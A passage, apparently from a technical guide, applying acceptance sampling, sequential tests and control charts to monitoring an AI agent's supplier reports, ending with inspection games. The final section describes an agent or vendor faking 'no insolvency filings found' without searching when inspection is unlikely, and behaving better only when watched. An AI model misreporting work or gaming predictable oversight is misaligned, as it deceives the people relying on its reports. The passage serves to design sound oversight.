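The second inspector would reject 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.8% of the reports in a batch that is 10% unfit, so the batch passes more often than it should. The 32% in the last row is the share of previously merged human-written patches that METR's software maintainers rejected. At that rate, an inspector would reject about 26 of 80 reports even if all of them were fit, and the chance of rejecting seven or fewer would be about one in a million.

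The company can correct for this by choosing a new acceptance number based on the reported shares. For the inspector who misses 20% and wrongly rejects 5%, the reported share is 8% when 4% of outputs are unfit, and 12.5% when 10% are. Raising the acceptance number from 7 to 11 brings the chance of accepting a batch with 4% unfit back up to about 97%, but it also raises the chance of accepting one with 10% unfit to 70%. With an acceptance number of 9, those chances are 89% and 45%. No acceptance number restores both of the original figures, because her mistakes have brought the two reported shares closer together.

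The reset is almost pointless for the inspector with the 32% rate. With an acceptance number of 36, about 99% of batches at 4% unfit would pass, but so would about 97% of batches at 10% unfit. Distinguishing the two kinds of batch with the customary risks would take about 3,700 verdicts, three times as many as there are reports.

A company with another 80 or so expert hours could use them for second opinions or to inspect more reports. Suppose each expert misses 20% of unfit reports and wrongly rejects 5% of fit ones. If two experts read the same 80 reports and a third settled disagreements, the company would accept about 98% of batches in which 4% of reports are unfit, and 50% of batches in which 10% are. If one expert read 160 reports and the company accepted batches with up to 19 rejections, it would accept about 97% and 46%. The two approaches are therefore about equally good for deciding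 whether to accept a batch. But the larger sample works only if the company knows the expert's error rates well enough to set the limit at 19, and it learns those rates partly from second opinions.

### Stopping early when the answer is clear

In many months, double sampling would let the company decide before the expert has read 80 reports. She might read 50 first. The company accepts the batch if three or fewer are unfit and rejects it if seven or more are. If four to six are unfit, she reads another 50, and the company accepts the batch if eight or fewer of the 100 are unfit.

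This plan accepts 98.4% of batches when 4% of reports are unfit and 39% when 10% are, so it is slightly stricter than the single sample of 80. The expert reads an average of 57 reports at 4% unfit and 76 at 10%. She saves about 23 hours in a good month but has to read 100 reports in an unlucky one. The Department of Defense's rules require each sample to come from the whole batch. If the first 50 reports came from early June and the second 50 from late June, the two samples could reflect different rates of unfit reports.

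*Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that double sampling is awkward when each round of testing takes days, as with microbiological tests of food. Checking a round of supplier reports doesn't take days, although purchasing managers may have to wait for the second round. In a standard on two-stage plans for audits, ISO (2022) considers such plans preferable where inspection is costly or where the delay and uncertainty of a possible second round don't matter.

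With Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, the company checks after every report whether it can accept or reject the batch. It first chooses an acceptable p, say 4%, and an unacceptable one, say 10%. It then keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if p is 10% divided by their probability if p is 4%. An unfit report multiplies the ratio by 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5, and a fit one multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.96 = 0.9375. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the company rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105.

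If the first 35 reports are all fit, the company can accept the batch at once. Each unfit report raises the number of fit reports needed for acceptance by about 14. By Wald's approximations, the expert would read an average of 79 reports if 4% of the batch were unfit and 71 if 10% were, compared with 150 in a single sample with similar risks. For an excellent agent with 1% unfit, she would read about 41. She would read the most, about 110 on average, if about 6.6% were unfit. Such a batch could take many more, so companies usually set a maximum.

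The test assumes that she reads the reports in random order and judges each one before deciding whether to continue. The part of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) on sequential plans covers data, records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured items, so applying the method to written reports is only a small extension.

Stopping early biases the estimate of p. Suppose the expert stops as soon as she finds an eighth unfit report, since the batch will fail whatever else she finds. The decision is the same as if she had read all 80, but because she stopped just after an unfit report, the share of unfit reports in what she read will tend to be too high. Stopping whenever the results happen to look good is worse, because it also changes the decision, and the calculated risks no longer apply.

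### Using scores instead of verdicts

A report with no penalty points and one with nine are both fit, although the second was close to the 10-point limit. A variables plan uses this information. The expert records each report's score, and the company calculates the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread). It accepts the batch if the limit is far enough above the average:

(limit − average) ÷ standard deviation ≥ k

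If the company allows a 5% risk of rejecting a batch in which 4% of reports are unfit, and a 10% risk of accepting one in which 10% are unfit, k is about 1.49 and the expert needs to read about 82 reports instead of 150. If the company already knew the standard deviation from earlier months, 39 would be enough.

These savings depend on the scores following a known distribution, usually the bell-shaped normal one. The supplier reports' penalty points probably wouldn't, because they are whole numbers and most reports have only a few. Also, a single missed bankruptcy makes a report unfit whatever its points. Suppose the average is 2 points and the standard deviation is 3. The limit is then 2.67 standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution implies that about 0.4% of reports are over it. If another 4% of reports missed a bankruptcy but had few penalty points, the company would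 accept the batch without noticing them.

Variables plans are better suited to measurements such as the time an agent takes to answer a customer, once the company has checked that the extreme values fit the assumed distribution. Counting the unfit supplier reports takes more expert time but requires much weaker assumptions.

### Sampling by risk or confidence

The company may know in advance where the agent is likely to go wrong. Suppose 300 of the reports are on small private firms with poor records, and 12% of those are unfit. The other 900 are on larger firms, and 1.3% of those are unfit. In total, 48 of the 1,200 reports are unfit, or 4%.

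A stratified sample takes a fixed number at random from each group. The Department of Defense's standard sets these numbers in proportion to the groups' sizes, which here means 20 reports on small firms and 60 on large ones. This guarantees that neither group is left out by chance, but it only reduces the standard error of the estimate from 2.2 points to 2.1.

Reading more of the riskier reports improves precision more. The best split is about 39 small firms and 41 large ones, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. A plain random sample would need about 110 reports to match that, so the split saves about 30 hours. The reports could also be grouped by whether the agent stated high or low confidence.

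With an uneven split, the company can no longer count unfit reports and compare the total with 7. The expert would find about five unfit reports on average, or 6.5% of her sample, even though only 4% of the batch is unfit. She has to weight each group by its share of the batch:

estimated p = 0.25 × share unfit among small firms + 0.75 × share unfit among large firms

An unfit report on a small firm then raises the estimate by 0.6 points, and one on a large firm raises it by 1.8 points. The company can compare the estimate with a cutoff it chooses, but it should calculate that cutoff's risks separately.

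If the company is wrong about which group is riskier, the estimate is still valid but less precise. If both groups were actually 4% unfit, the uneven split would give a standard error of 2.4 points, larger than without stratifying. Choi and colleagues' equal split between confidence groups did badly for a similar reason.

Sampling by the harm an error would cause is different, although people often call both "risk-based". The company might want to read more reports on its largest suppliers because mistakes there are expensive. It may then need a separate limit for those reports and a large enough sample of them to test it. Twenty reports on large suppliers can contribute to the overall estimate, but they are too few to support a decision about large suppliers alone.

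### Errors that come in groups

An agent can make the same mistake many times. If it misreads the format of one country's insolvency register, it may get every supplier in that country wrong. An expert might check reports country by country because she then has to open each register only once. But ten reports that share an error don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

If the sample consists of groups of k reports, and r is the correlation between reports in the same group, then:

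effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means reports in a group are no more alike than any others, while 1 means they are all fit or all unfit together. Suppose the expert reads eight groups of ten and r is 0.3. When p is 4%, if one report is unfit, another in the same group has about a 33% chance of being unfit too. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so her 80 reports estimate p about as precisely as 22 independent ones would. The standard error almost doubles, from 2.2 percentage points to 4.2.

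Even a weak correlation of r = 0.05 reduces the information in the 80 reports to that of 55 independent ones. With r at 1, they provide only as much information as eight, and one bad group is enough to put the count over 7. If 4% of groups were bad, the company would then reject 28% of batches, compared with 1.5% if the reports were independent.

The expert can avoid most of this loss by drawing her 80 reports at random from the whole month. The probability of finding a given number of unfit reports then depends only on how many the batch contains, not on how they are grouped. The correlation still matters if the company wants to predict next month's quality, because June's 1,200 reports provide less evidence about the agent than 1,200 independent reports would. Random selection also doesn't prevent the expert from repeating the same error across her verdicts, for example because she misunderstands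 the specification.

### Mood's and Deming's objection

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood raised a problem for the whole method. Suppose every report has the same independent 4% chance of being unfit, month after month. Whether the expert finds no unfit reports or ten in her sample of 80, the other 1,120 will contain about 45 on average. The sample can't help predict the rest, because the chance is already known and each report is independent of the others. If she accepted one month's batch and rejected another's, she would be treating two equally good batches differently because of luck.

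W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality in industry, advised buyers to compare the cost of inspecting one item with the cost of letting a defective one through. He concluded that a buyer should inspect nothing if the fraction of defective items is always below the first cost divided by the second, and everything if it is always above.

Suppose an expert hour costs $100 and an unfit report costs the company $500. The break-even share is $100 ÷ $500 = 20%. When 4% of reports are unfit, reading one prevents only $20 of harm on average, so under Deming's rule the company wouldn't inspect any. If the expert missed 20% of unfit reports, the break-even share would be 25%. If an unfit report instead cost $5,000, the break-even share would be 2% and the expert would have to read all 1,200.

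An agent's quality can change from month to month. A register may change its format, a vendor may replace the underlying model, or the company may start asking about a new kind of supplier. Months also differ because some errors affect several reports at once. If reports fall into groups of 20 and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, a month's true share of unfit reports would typically differ from the 4% average by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if errors were independent.

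Whether this justifies sampling depends on the costs as well as the variation. Suppose an unfit report costs $2,000, which puts the break-even share at 5%. One agent is always 4% unfit. Another is 2% unfit in four months out of five and 12% unfit in the fifth, which also averages 4%. If a batch fails, a faultless expert reads the rest of it, and correcting the unfit reports costs nothing extra. The average monthly costs, including harm, would be:

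| Policy | Agent always 4% unfit | Agent usually 2%, sometimes 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Read none | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Read all 1,200 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Read 80, and the rest if more than 7 are unfit | $98,000 | $74,000 |

Deming is right about the constant agent, for which sampling costs $2,000 a month more than reading nothing. For the variable agent, sampling saves $22,000 a month, because most of the extra reading happens in the months when more reports are unfit. But if an unfit report cost only $500, the company would lose money by reading the rest of a failed batch even from the variable agent, because its 12% months would still be below the break-even share of 20%.

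### Testing whether an agent's quality varies

The reply to Mood is easy to assert, so a company should check it against its own counts. Suppose two agents each produce 38 unfit reports in a year of monthly samples of 80:

| Agent | Unfit reports found each month |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 5, 4, 1, 3, 6, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 9, 1, 2, 11, 2, 1, 4 |

If p were constant, the monthly counts would vary only through sampling chance. To test this, the company squares the difference between each month's count and the monthly average, adds up the squares, and divides the total by 80 × p × (1 − p), with p estimated from the whole year. With 12 months and a constant p, the result would exceed 19.7 only about 5% of the time. The result is 7 for agent A and 41 for agent B. Sampling can therefore separate agent B's good months from its bad ones, but there is no evidence yet that it does so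 for agent A.

A low result doesn't prove that quality is constant. If the true share usually moved between 3% and 5%, a year of samples would probably not reveal it. But variation that small gives the company little reason to reject a batch. If the expert found eight unfit reports in such a month, the best estimate would be that only about 5% of the unread reports were unfit. For the agent whose reports are sometimes 12% unfit, finding eight would almost certainly mean that the share that month was 12%.

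Published evidence that agents vary in this way is indirect. In METR's study, the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers differed widely between software projects, and in the Galen study, the models did much worse on drug recipes than on medical theory. Quality depended on the material in both studies, so a month with more difficult suppliers should produce more unfit reports. But neither study followed one agent through successive batches of similar work, the case where the objection is strongest.

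The Department of Defense requires the items in a batch to come from essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time, so that one figure can describe them all. This is in tension with using sampling to sort batches, which is most useful when conditions differ from one batch to the next. An agent with fixed instructions, a fixed model and a steady mix of suppliers would fully meet the requirement, but it would also be the best case for Deming's rule.

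Even then, the company has to know p to choose between reading everything and reading nothing. Mood's result assumes that p is known, but for a new agent it isn't. If the first 80 reports include eight unfit ones, p is plausibly anywhere from about 4% to 19%, and the company has learned something about the other 1,120 because they came from the same agent. After a year of steady counts, it will have 960 verdicts and know p to within about 1.2 points. Another 80 would barely change that estimate, and the main reason to read them would be that the agent may have changed since the last sample.

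## How often to inspect when quality can change

The quality of an agent's reports can get worse from one month to the next, so the company has to decide how long it can go without checking them. We assume here that the agent does not react to inspection and, unless stated otherwise, that the expert makes no mistakes.

### The cost of waiting until the end of the month

Suppose the share of unfit reports jumps from 4% to 15% on the first of the month, and purchasing managers use the reports as they arrive. By the end of the month they have received 180 unfit reports instead of 48. The expert then reads her sample of 80. With an acceptance number of 7, the batch has about a 7% chance of passing, and if it passes, another month of unfit reports follows. On average, 180 ÷ 0.93, or about 194, unfit reports go out before the company rejects a batch.

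If the jump comes in the middle of the month, the average number of unfit reports sent out is again nearly 190. Only 90 go out before the check, but the whole batch is then 9.5% unfit and passes about half the time. The company could hold all reports back until the check, but some managers would then wait a month to sign a contract.

German hospitals have the same problem, with a longer delay. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a system in which regulators compare each hospital's annual results with national targets. Up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any intervention, and the annual averages hide trends within the year.

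### Spreading the same 80 checks over the month

With 20 working days in a month, the agent writes 60 reports a day and the expert can read four of them, chosen at random. Her hours stay the same, but she needs a rule for combining the small daily counts. The usual one is the cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score C that rises with each unfit report, falls with each fit one, and never drops below zero:

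new C = max(0, old C + W)

W = ln(0.15 ÷ 0.04) = 1.322 for an unfit report

W = ln(0.85 ÷ 0.96) = −0.122 for a fit report

The 4% is the usual share of unfit reports, and the 15% is a share the company wants to detect quickly. An unfit report moves the score about 11 times as far as a fit one, so the expert can add 11 for each unfit report and subtract 1 for each fit one. The company investigates when the score reaches a set limit. If the limit is 45, five unfit reports with no more than ten fit ones among them are enough to trigger an investigation.

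The two standard measures of such a rule are the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*). The table shows both for the supplier reports, with false alarms expressed as a yearly chance and delays given for a jump to 15%.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average checks before the alarm | Unfit reports sent out by then |
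|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end check of 80 | 17% | 86 | 194 |
| Running score, limit 45 | 17% | 51 | 116 |
| Running score, limit 40 | 29% | 45 | 102 |
| Running score, limit 30 | 70% | 33 | 73 |

With a limit of 45, false alarms are as rare as under the month-end check, but the company notices the jump after about 13 working days, and 78 fewer unfit reports go out. With a lower limit, the company notices the jump even sooner but carries out more investigations that find nothing.

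The running score has no such advantage when the change is small. If the share rises only to 8%, both methods take a little over three months on average to detect it. Hubig and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated hospital data. For hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year, most charts failed to detect a real deterioration within the year.

Other comparisons show a larger gain from using a running record. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* reports simulations of how quickly charts detect a change in how often doctors order unnecessary bone scans. A chart that judged each period separately took 23.0 quarters on average. A cumulative-sum chart took 6.7, and a moving average that gives recent results more weight took 5.5. The gain depends on the charts' settings and the size of the change, so the company should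 calculate it for its own case.

The company also has to know the agent's usual share of unfit reports. If it assumes 4% and the share is really 5%, the score with a limit of 45 gives a false alarm every 22 months on average instead of every 64. For a new agent, Ross and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need this figure. After each verdict, the method splits the record at every possible point and tests whether unfit reports are more common after the split than before. They set it to average 500 checks between false alarms, and in simulations with 5% of reports unfit, it averaged between 620 and 640.

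An automated grader could shorten the delay because it reads all 60 reports a day. The earlier grader with an f of 1% and an m of 60% would reject 2.6% of the reports before the jump and 6.9% after it. Each of its verdicts provides less evidence than one of the expert's, but it gives 15 times as many, so it provides about four times as much evidence per day. A running score of its verdicts would probably detect the jump in about four working days. But if the grader misses the new kind of error, its score will barely change, and only the expert's checks of four reports a day could detect the jump.

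### Looking repeatedly at growing data

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the company runs it once. Suppose that, instead of keeping a running score, the company ran the test every Friday on all the verdicts so far and acted the first time the result crossed the threshold. Each test would add another opportunity for a false alarm. The chance of at least one would be about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and about 19% with ten. If the company kept testing forever, a false alarm would be certain.

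Tests based on e-values avoid this problem. Such a test works like a $1 bet against the claim that at most 4% of reports are unfit. The stake changes like the ratio in Wald's sequential test, but with 15% instead of 10% as the unacceptable share, so an unfit report multiplies it by 3.75 and a fit one by 0.885. If exactly 4% are unfit, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 3.75 + 0.96 × 0.885 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the company raises an alarm only when the stake reaches $20, it can therefore check after every report and stop whenever it likes, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

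If the agent is at 15% from the start, the stake takes a little under 40 checks on average to reach $20. But the bet is slow to detect a decline after a long good period. After a year at 4%, the stake would be so small that it would take about eight months at 15% just to get back to $1. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero, which is equivalent to resetting the stake to $1 whenever it drops below that. However, the chart lacks the bet's permanent 5% limit on false alarms. The bet is therefore better for judging a new version of the agent, and the chart is better for detecting a change that could come at any time.

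A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It is a series of intervals, one after each report, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true share of unfit reports. Each interval has to be wider than an ordinary one. If 8 of the first 80 reports are unfit, the ordinary interval runs from about 4% to 19%, while one standard confidence sequence runs from 2.5% to 24.5%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses sequential testing to check whether a new version of an AI agent is worse than the old one. In one example, the agent should pass 90% of its trials, and the test has to detect a fall to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's sequential test needs an average of 52 trials if the agent still passes 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. However, the paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is about half as many trials as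 the fixed test needs.

Bhardwaj also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", which seems sensible when there is little evidence. If an agent passes 45 of 50 trials and the requirement is 85%, the confidence interval extends below 85% and the verdict is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, the verdict is a pass. But these intervals assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. A team that kept adding trials until the verdict changed would need a sequential test or a confidence sequence instead.

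### Inspecting less after a good record

The Department of Defense's sampling standard adjusts inspection to the results of earlier batches. If the company rejects two out of five consecutive batches, it moves to tightened inspection. For the supplier reports, the sample stays at 80, but the acceptance number falls from 7 to 5. This lowers the chance of accepting a batch that is 10% unfit from 45% to 18%, and one that is 4% unfit from 98.5% to 90%. The company returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. After ten in a row, if production is steady and the samples contained few unfit items, it may move to reduced inspection, with a sample of 32.

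These rules suit a factory that ships a batch every day better than an agent with monthly batches. Tightened inspection would start after two bad months at the earliest, and reduced inspection after ten good ones. Weekly batches of 300 would allow faster changes, but the tables require experts to inspect 50 reports from each batch, which would take 200 hours a month.

Skip-lot plans leave whole batches unread once the agent's record is good enough. The company might inspect one month in two, chosen at random, and save an average of 40 expert hours a month. But if the share of unfit reports jumped to 15%, it would have a 0.5 × 0.93 = 46.5% chance of rejecting each month's batch, and about 387 unfit reports would go out on average. If the expert read 40 reports every month with an acceptance number of 4, she would work the same average hours and about 244 unfit reports would go out. Skipping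 batches makes more sense when each inspection has a large fixed cost, such as a site visit.

Harold Dodge's continuous sampling plan of 1943 does without batches. As Hryniewicz (2011) explains in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, the inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction s. As soon as she finds a bad item, she goes back to checking everything. If the share of unfit reports stays at p and she corrects the ones she finds, then in the long run:

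share read = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^i)

share unfit among reports sent out = p × (1 − share read)

With a run of 50 and a fraction of one in 45, the results for 1,200 reports a month are:

| True share unfit | Reports read each month | Share unfit among reports sent out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 70 | 1.9% |
| 4% | 179 | 3.4% |
| 6% | 401 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 978 | 1.8% |
| 15% | 1,185 | 0.2% |

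On average, no more than about 4% of the reports the managers receive are unfit, however many unfit reports the agent writes, because the expert reads more when the agent does worse. If 15% of the agent's reports were unfit, she would have to read almost every report. That would take 60 hours a day, so the company would have to slow the agent down or stop it.

If the share of unfit reports jumps to 15% while she is reading one in 45, she finds an unfit one after about 300 reports, or five working days. That is much faster than the running score, but false alarms are much more frequent. When a steady 4% of reports are unfit, she finds one about every 1,125 reports, roughly once a month, and then has to read 168 on average to get 50 fit ones in a row. If she wrongly rejects 5% of fit reports and misses 20% of unfit ones, that average rises to nearly 800.

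Hryniewicz considers this return to full checking after a single bad item the plan's weakest point. In a 1951 version, Dodge and Mary Torrey resumed full checking only if a second bad item turned up within a set number of sampled items after the first. This avoids full checking after an isolated error but slows the response to a sudden drop in quality, so in another version they had the inspector check the next four items after the first bad one. Later plans have several levels and sample even less as the run of good items gets longer.

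Dodge's limit also assumes that p stays constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit if p can change. For the plan above, that limit is (45 − 1) ÷ (45 + 50), or 46%. Reaching it would require every report to be fit while the expert reads them all and unfit as soon as she starts sampling, which is very unlikely for an agent that does not react to inspection. For a sudden jump in p, Hryniewicz describes a more realistic measure that F. S. Hillier introduced in 1964. By that measure, even the worst jump would let through, on average, only about 37 more unfit reports than a 4% limit allows.

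### When a good record stops counting

An agent's good record is useful only while the agent stays the same. A new underlying model, a rewritten prompt or a new search tool can suddenly change the share of unfit reports.

Bhardwaj illustrates this with a customer-support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. Bhardwaj calls such failures a daily reality but gives no source for these figures, so they don't show how common or large such drops are.

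Pooling old verdicts with new ones can hide a drop of this kind. Suppose the company has 960 verdicts from a year in which 4% of reports were unfit, and then 80 on reports from a new version, 15% of which are unfit. The pooled share of unfit reports is 4.8%, which makes a serious problem look slight.

Bhardwaj allows a test to start from the results of an earlier version, as long as the two versions' pass rates differ by no more than half the drop that the test is meant to detect. But the company can't know how much the rates differ until it has tested the new version. In the example with 90% and 80%, twenty passes and no failures from the old version would be enough for the new version to pass before it had done any trials. It seems safer to use the old results only for planning how many trials to run.

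A known change should therefore start a new batch, even in the middle of a month. The expert could read the new version's first reports under Wald's test, with 4% as the acceptable share, 15% as the unacceptable one, and the customary risks of 5% and 10%. By Wald's approximations, she would read about 31 reports on average if the new version was at 4% and 25 if it was at 15%. The company could hold the reports back until she had finished. Six changes a year would add about 190 hours to the 960 she already spends.

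A new kind of request can change p even if the agent stays the same. Jarmak recommends giving coding agents more authority within one class of action at a time, and not counting evidence from one class towards another. By the same reasoning, if the company starts asking about small private firms abroad, those reports should form their own batch. A good record on large listed firms should still count for reports on such firms, but it shouldn't reduce inspection of the new batch.

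Small changes are harder to judge. A new instruction about the layout of the report probably won't affect whether the agent finds insolvency filings, but it could. The company could have the old and new versions write reports on the same 20 suppliers and compare the reports. If the findings and ratings match, the company has some reason to keep the record, although 20 pairs could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

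When a vendor changes the model without saying so, the company doesn't know when to start again. It can use the contract to require notice of model changes, or pay for a fixed version. Otherwise it has to rely on the running score to detect a change. After an alarm, Ross and colleagues discard everything from before the detected change and start again. The same rule is reasonable for the supplier reports once the company has ruled out a false alarm.

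Changes in how the agent works may give an earlier warning. Bhardwaj summarises each run in a "behavioural fingerprint", which includes the run's length and pattern of steps. In the experiments, tests using these fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests of the pass rate detected none. But the agents passed every trial, so there was no loss of quality to detect, and experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation. If the supplier agent suddenly consulted half as many documents, the expert would have good reason to read more reports that week, but not to reject the batch.

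### Checks within one long task

The same trade-off arises within a single task. If an agent looks up the wrong company in its first step and the inspector checks only at the end, all the work in between is wasted.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should pause and ask its user to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time from one confirmed step to the end of the task:

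expected time = time to confirm the next checkpoint + P(no error) × time for the rest + the sum, over each step where the first error could be, of P(first error there) × (time to find, correct and redo + time for the rest)

More frequent checks take more time to confirm but leave fewer steps to search and redo. A program works backwards from the last step to pick the checkpoints that minimise the total time. In the image-editing task, each of the 12 steps had a 91% chance of being right, so the agent would complete the task correctly only about 32% of the time (0.91^12).

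Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

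The tasks in this comparison all contained an error, so the result shows how much time checkpoints save when something goes wrong. When nothing goes wrong, checkpoints only add time. If only the user's time matters, they therefore become less worthwhile as agents become more accurate. The researchers note that some errors, such as permanently deleting a file, may justify a mandatory check however accurate the agent is.

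The most useful point to check the supplier agent's work is probably right after it identifies the company, because using the wrong company's accounts is a critical error and is easy to see then. If a person needed two minutes to confirm each company, checking 1,200 reports a month would take 40 hours. If the agent picked the wrong company in 1% of reports, the person would spend about 3.3 hours for each of the 12 errors. At $100 an hour, that is $333 per error, which is less than the $500 that an unfit report might cost. A script could do most of this checking for almost nothing by comparing the registration number in the report with the one in the purchasing system.

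## When the agent can anticipate the inspection

The calculations so far assume that the agent writes the same reports whether or not anyone checks them. If the agent or its vendor can tell which reports the expert will read, her count may describe only those reports.

### The inspection game

Suppose an outside vendor runs the agent and pays $2 for each search of the insolvency register. The vendor could save this money by having the agent write "no insolvency filings found" without searching. Whether that pays depends on the gain g from the poor work (here $2), the probability q that the company inspects the report, the probability d that the inspection detects the fault, and the penalty L that follows. Good work pays when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

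q × d × L ≥ g

The smallest penalty that deters the vendor is therefore g ÷ (q × d). If 2% of suppliers have a filing, comparing a report with the register exposes a skipped search only 2% of the time. Suppose that comparing the report with the agent's activity log exposes a skipped search 80% of the time.

| What the company checks | q | d | Penalty needed per skipped search found |
|---|---|---|---|
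| 80 reports against the register | 6.7% | 2% | $1,500 |
| All 1,200 reports against the register | 100% | 2% | $100 |
| 32 reports against the log | 2.7% | 80% | $94 |
| 80 reports against the log | 6.7% | 80% | $37.50 |

Checking 80 reports in a way that usually exposes the fault deters the vendor more than checking all 1,200 in a way that rarely does.

If the vendor loses money only when a whole batch fails, the penalty has to be far larger. Suppose 2% of the reports are unfit for other reasons. Skipping every search saves the vendor $2,400 a month and raises the unfit share to about 4%. The usual plan (read 80, accept up to seven unfit) rejects such a batch only 1.5% of the time, so the penalty for a failed batch would have to be about $160,000 to offset the savings.

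### Why the inspector randomises

The condition above treats q as fixed, but the company can change it in response to the vendor. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version of this contest. If the company always inspects, the vendor does good work. If the vendor always does good work, the company can save money by not inspecting. The vendor then does better by cutting corners, and inspection becomes worthwhile again.

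Since no fixed choice is stable, both sides randomise. The company inspects just often enough that the vendor gains nothing by cutting corners, so q = g ÷ (d × L). The vendor cuts corners just often enough that the company gains nothing by inspecting more or less. This happens at Deming's break-even share, which was 20% when an expert hour cost $100 and an unfit report cost $500.

The size of the penalty doesn't affect how often the vendor cuts corners. If the penalty doubles, the company inspects half as often, and 20% of the reports are still unfit. But when Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated small populations in which people copy whoever is doing better, high penalties could eliminate cheating. When inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty again made no difference.

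The company can avoid the problem by committing to a fixed number of inspections. If the contract requires it to read 80 reports every month, it can't inspect less when the work looks good, so q doesn't fall. The rules for reducing inspection after a good record partly undo this commitment. A vendor could do careful work for ten months to bring the sample down from 80 to 32, and the penalty needed to deter skipped searches would then rise from $37.50 to $94.

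Commitment is harder when the company has only a few inspections. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can see when she uses one. Suppose she can make one visit in four weeks and the penalty equals the gain from a violation. Von Stengel's formula gives a 1/5 probability of visiting in the first week. If she has not yet visited, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week and 1/3 in the third, and if she still has not visited by the fourth week, she visits then. If she commits to this schedule in advance, the other side behaves well until the visit and is free to cheat afterwards.

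That game was designed for problems such as arms control, and its inspector catches a violation only if she is there when it happens. Supplier reports stay on file, so in July the expert can still check a report from the first week of June. If she waits until the month ends and then samples from all of it, the vendor can't count on any week going unchecked. The drawback is that purchasing managers may already have used the reports by then.

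### Fixed dates or random dates

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) studied whether inspections should happen on fixed or random dates. In their model, a firm's effort improves its quality, but the effect fades. The firm earns more when its reputation is good, and an inspection makes its true quality public. Effort today is therefore worthwhile for the firm only if an inspection is likely before the effect has worn off.

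Suppose the value of today's effort fades at a continuous rate of 20% a month, and effort is worthwhile only if the firm expects at least half of that value to last until the next inspection. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. For half the value to last that long, the dates can be at most ln(2) ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 months apart. With random inspections at a constant rate, the expected share that lasts is rate ÷ (rate + 0.2). A rate of 0.2 a month, or one inspection every five months on average, is enough. Random timing provides the same incentive with about 30% fewer inspections.

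However, random inspections provide less useful information, because some come soon after the last one, when the inspector already has a good idea of the firm's quality. Varas and his colleagues conclude that fixed dates are best when the inspector mainly wants to learn about quality, and random dates when she mainly wants to motivate effort. They give aircraft checks as an example of fixed reviews and restaurant hygiene visits as an example of random ones. When both goals matter, the best policy leaves a firm alone for a set time after each inspection, inspects some firms when that time is up, and inspects the rest at random after that.

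The model assumes that the inspector can commit to a policy and that firms care more about reputation than fines. Varas and colleagues expect direct financial incentives to strengthen the case for fixed dates. For the supplier reports, when the expert reads matters much less than which reports she reads. A check on the last day of every month is predictable, but if she chooses at random from everything delivered, she is as likely to pick a report from 3 June as one from 28 June.

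### Air quality on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provided an unusually good test of predictable inspection. To save money, it let many local sites measure particle pollution only once every six days, and it published the dates a year ahead. Daily measurements would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the monitoring cycle, from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from each other. Few other explanations fit, because hardly anything else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle.

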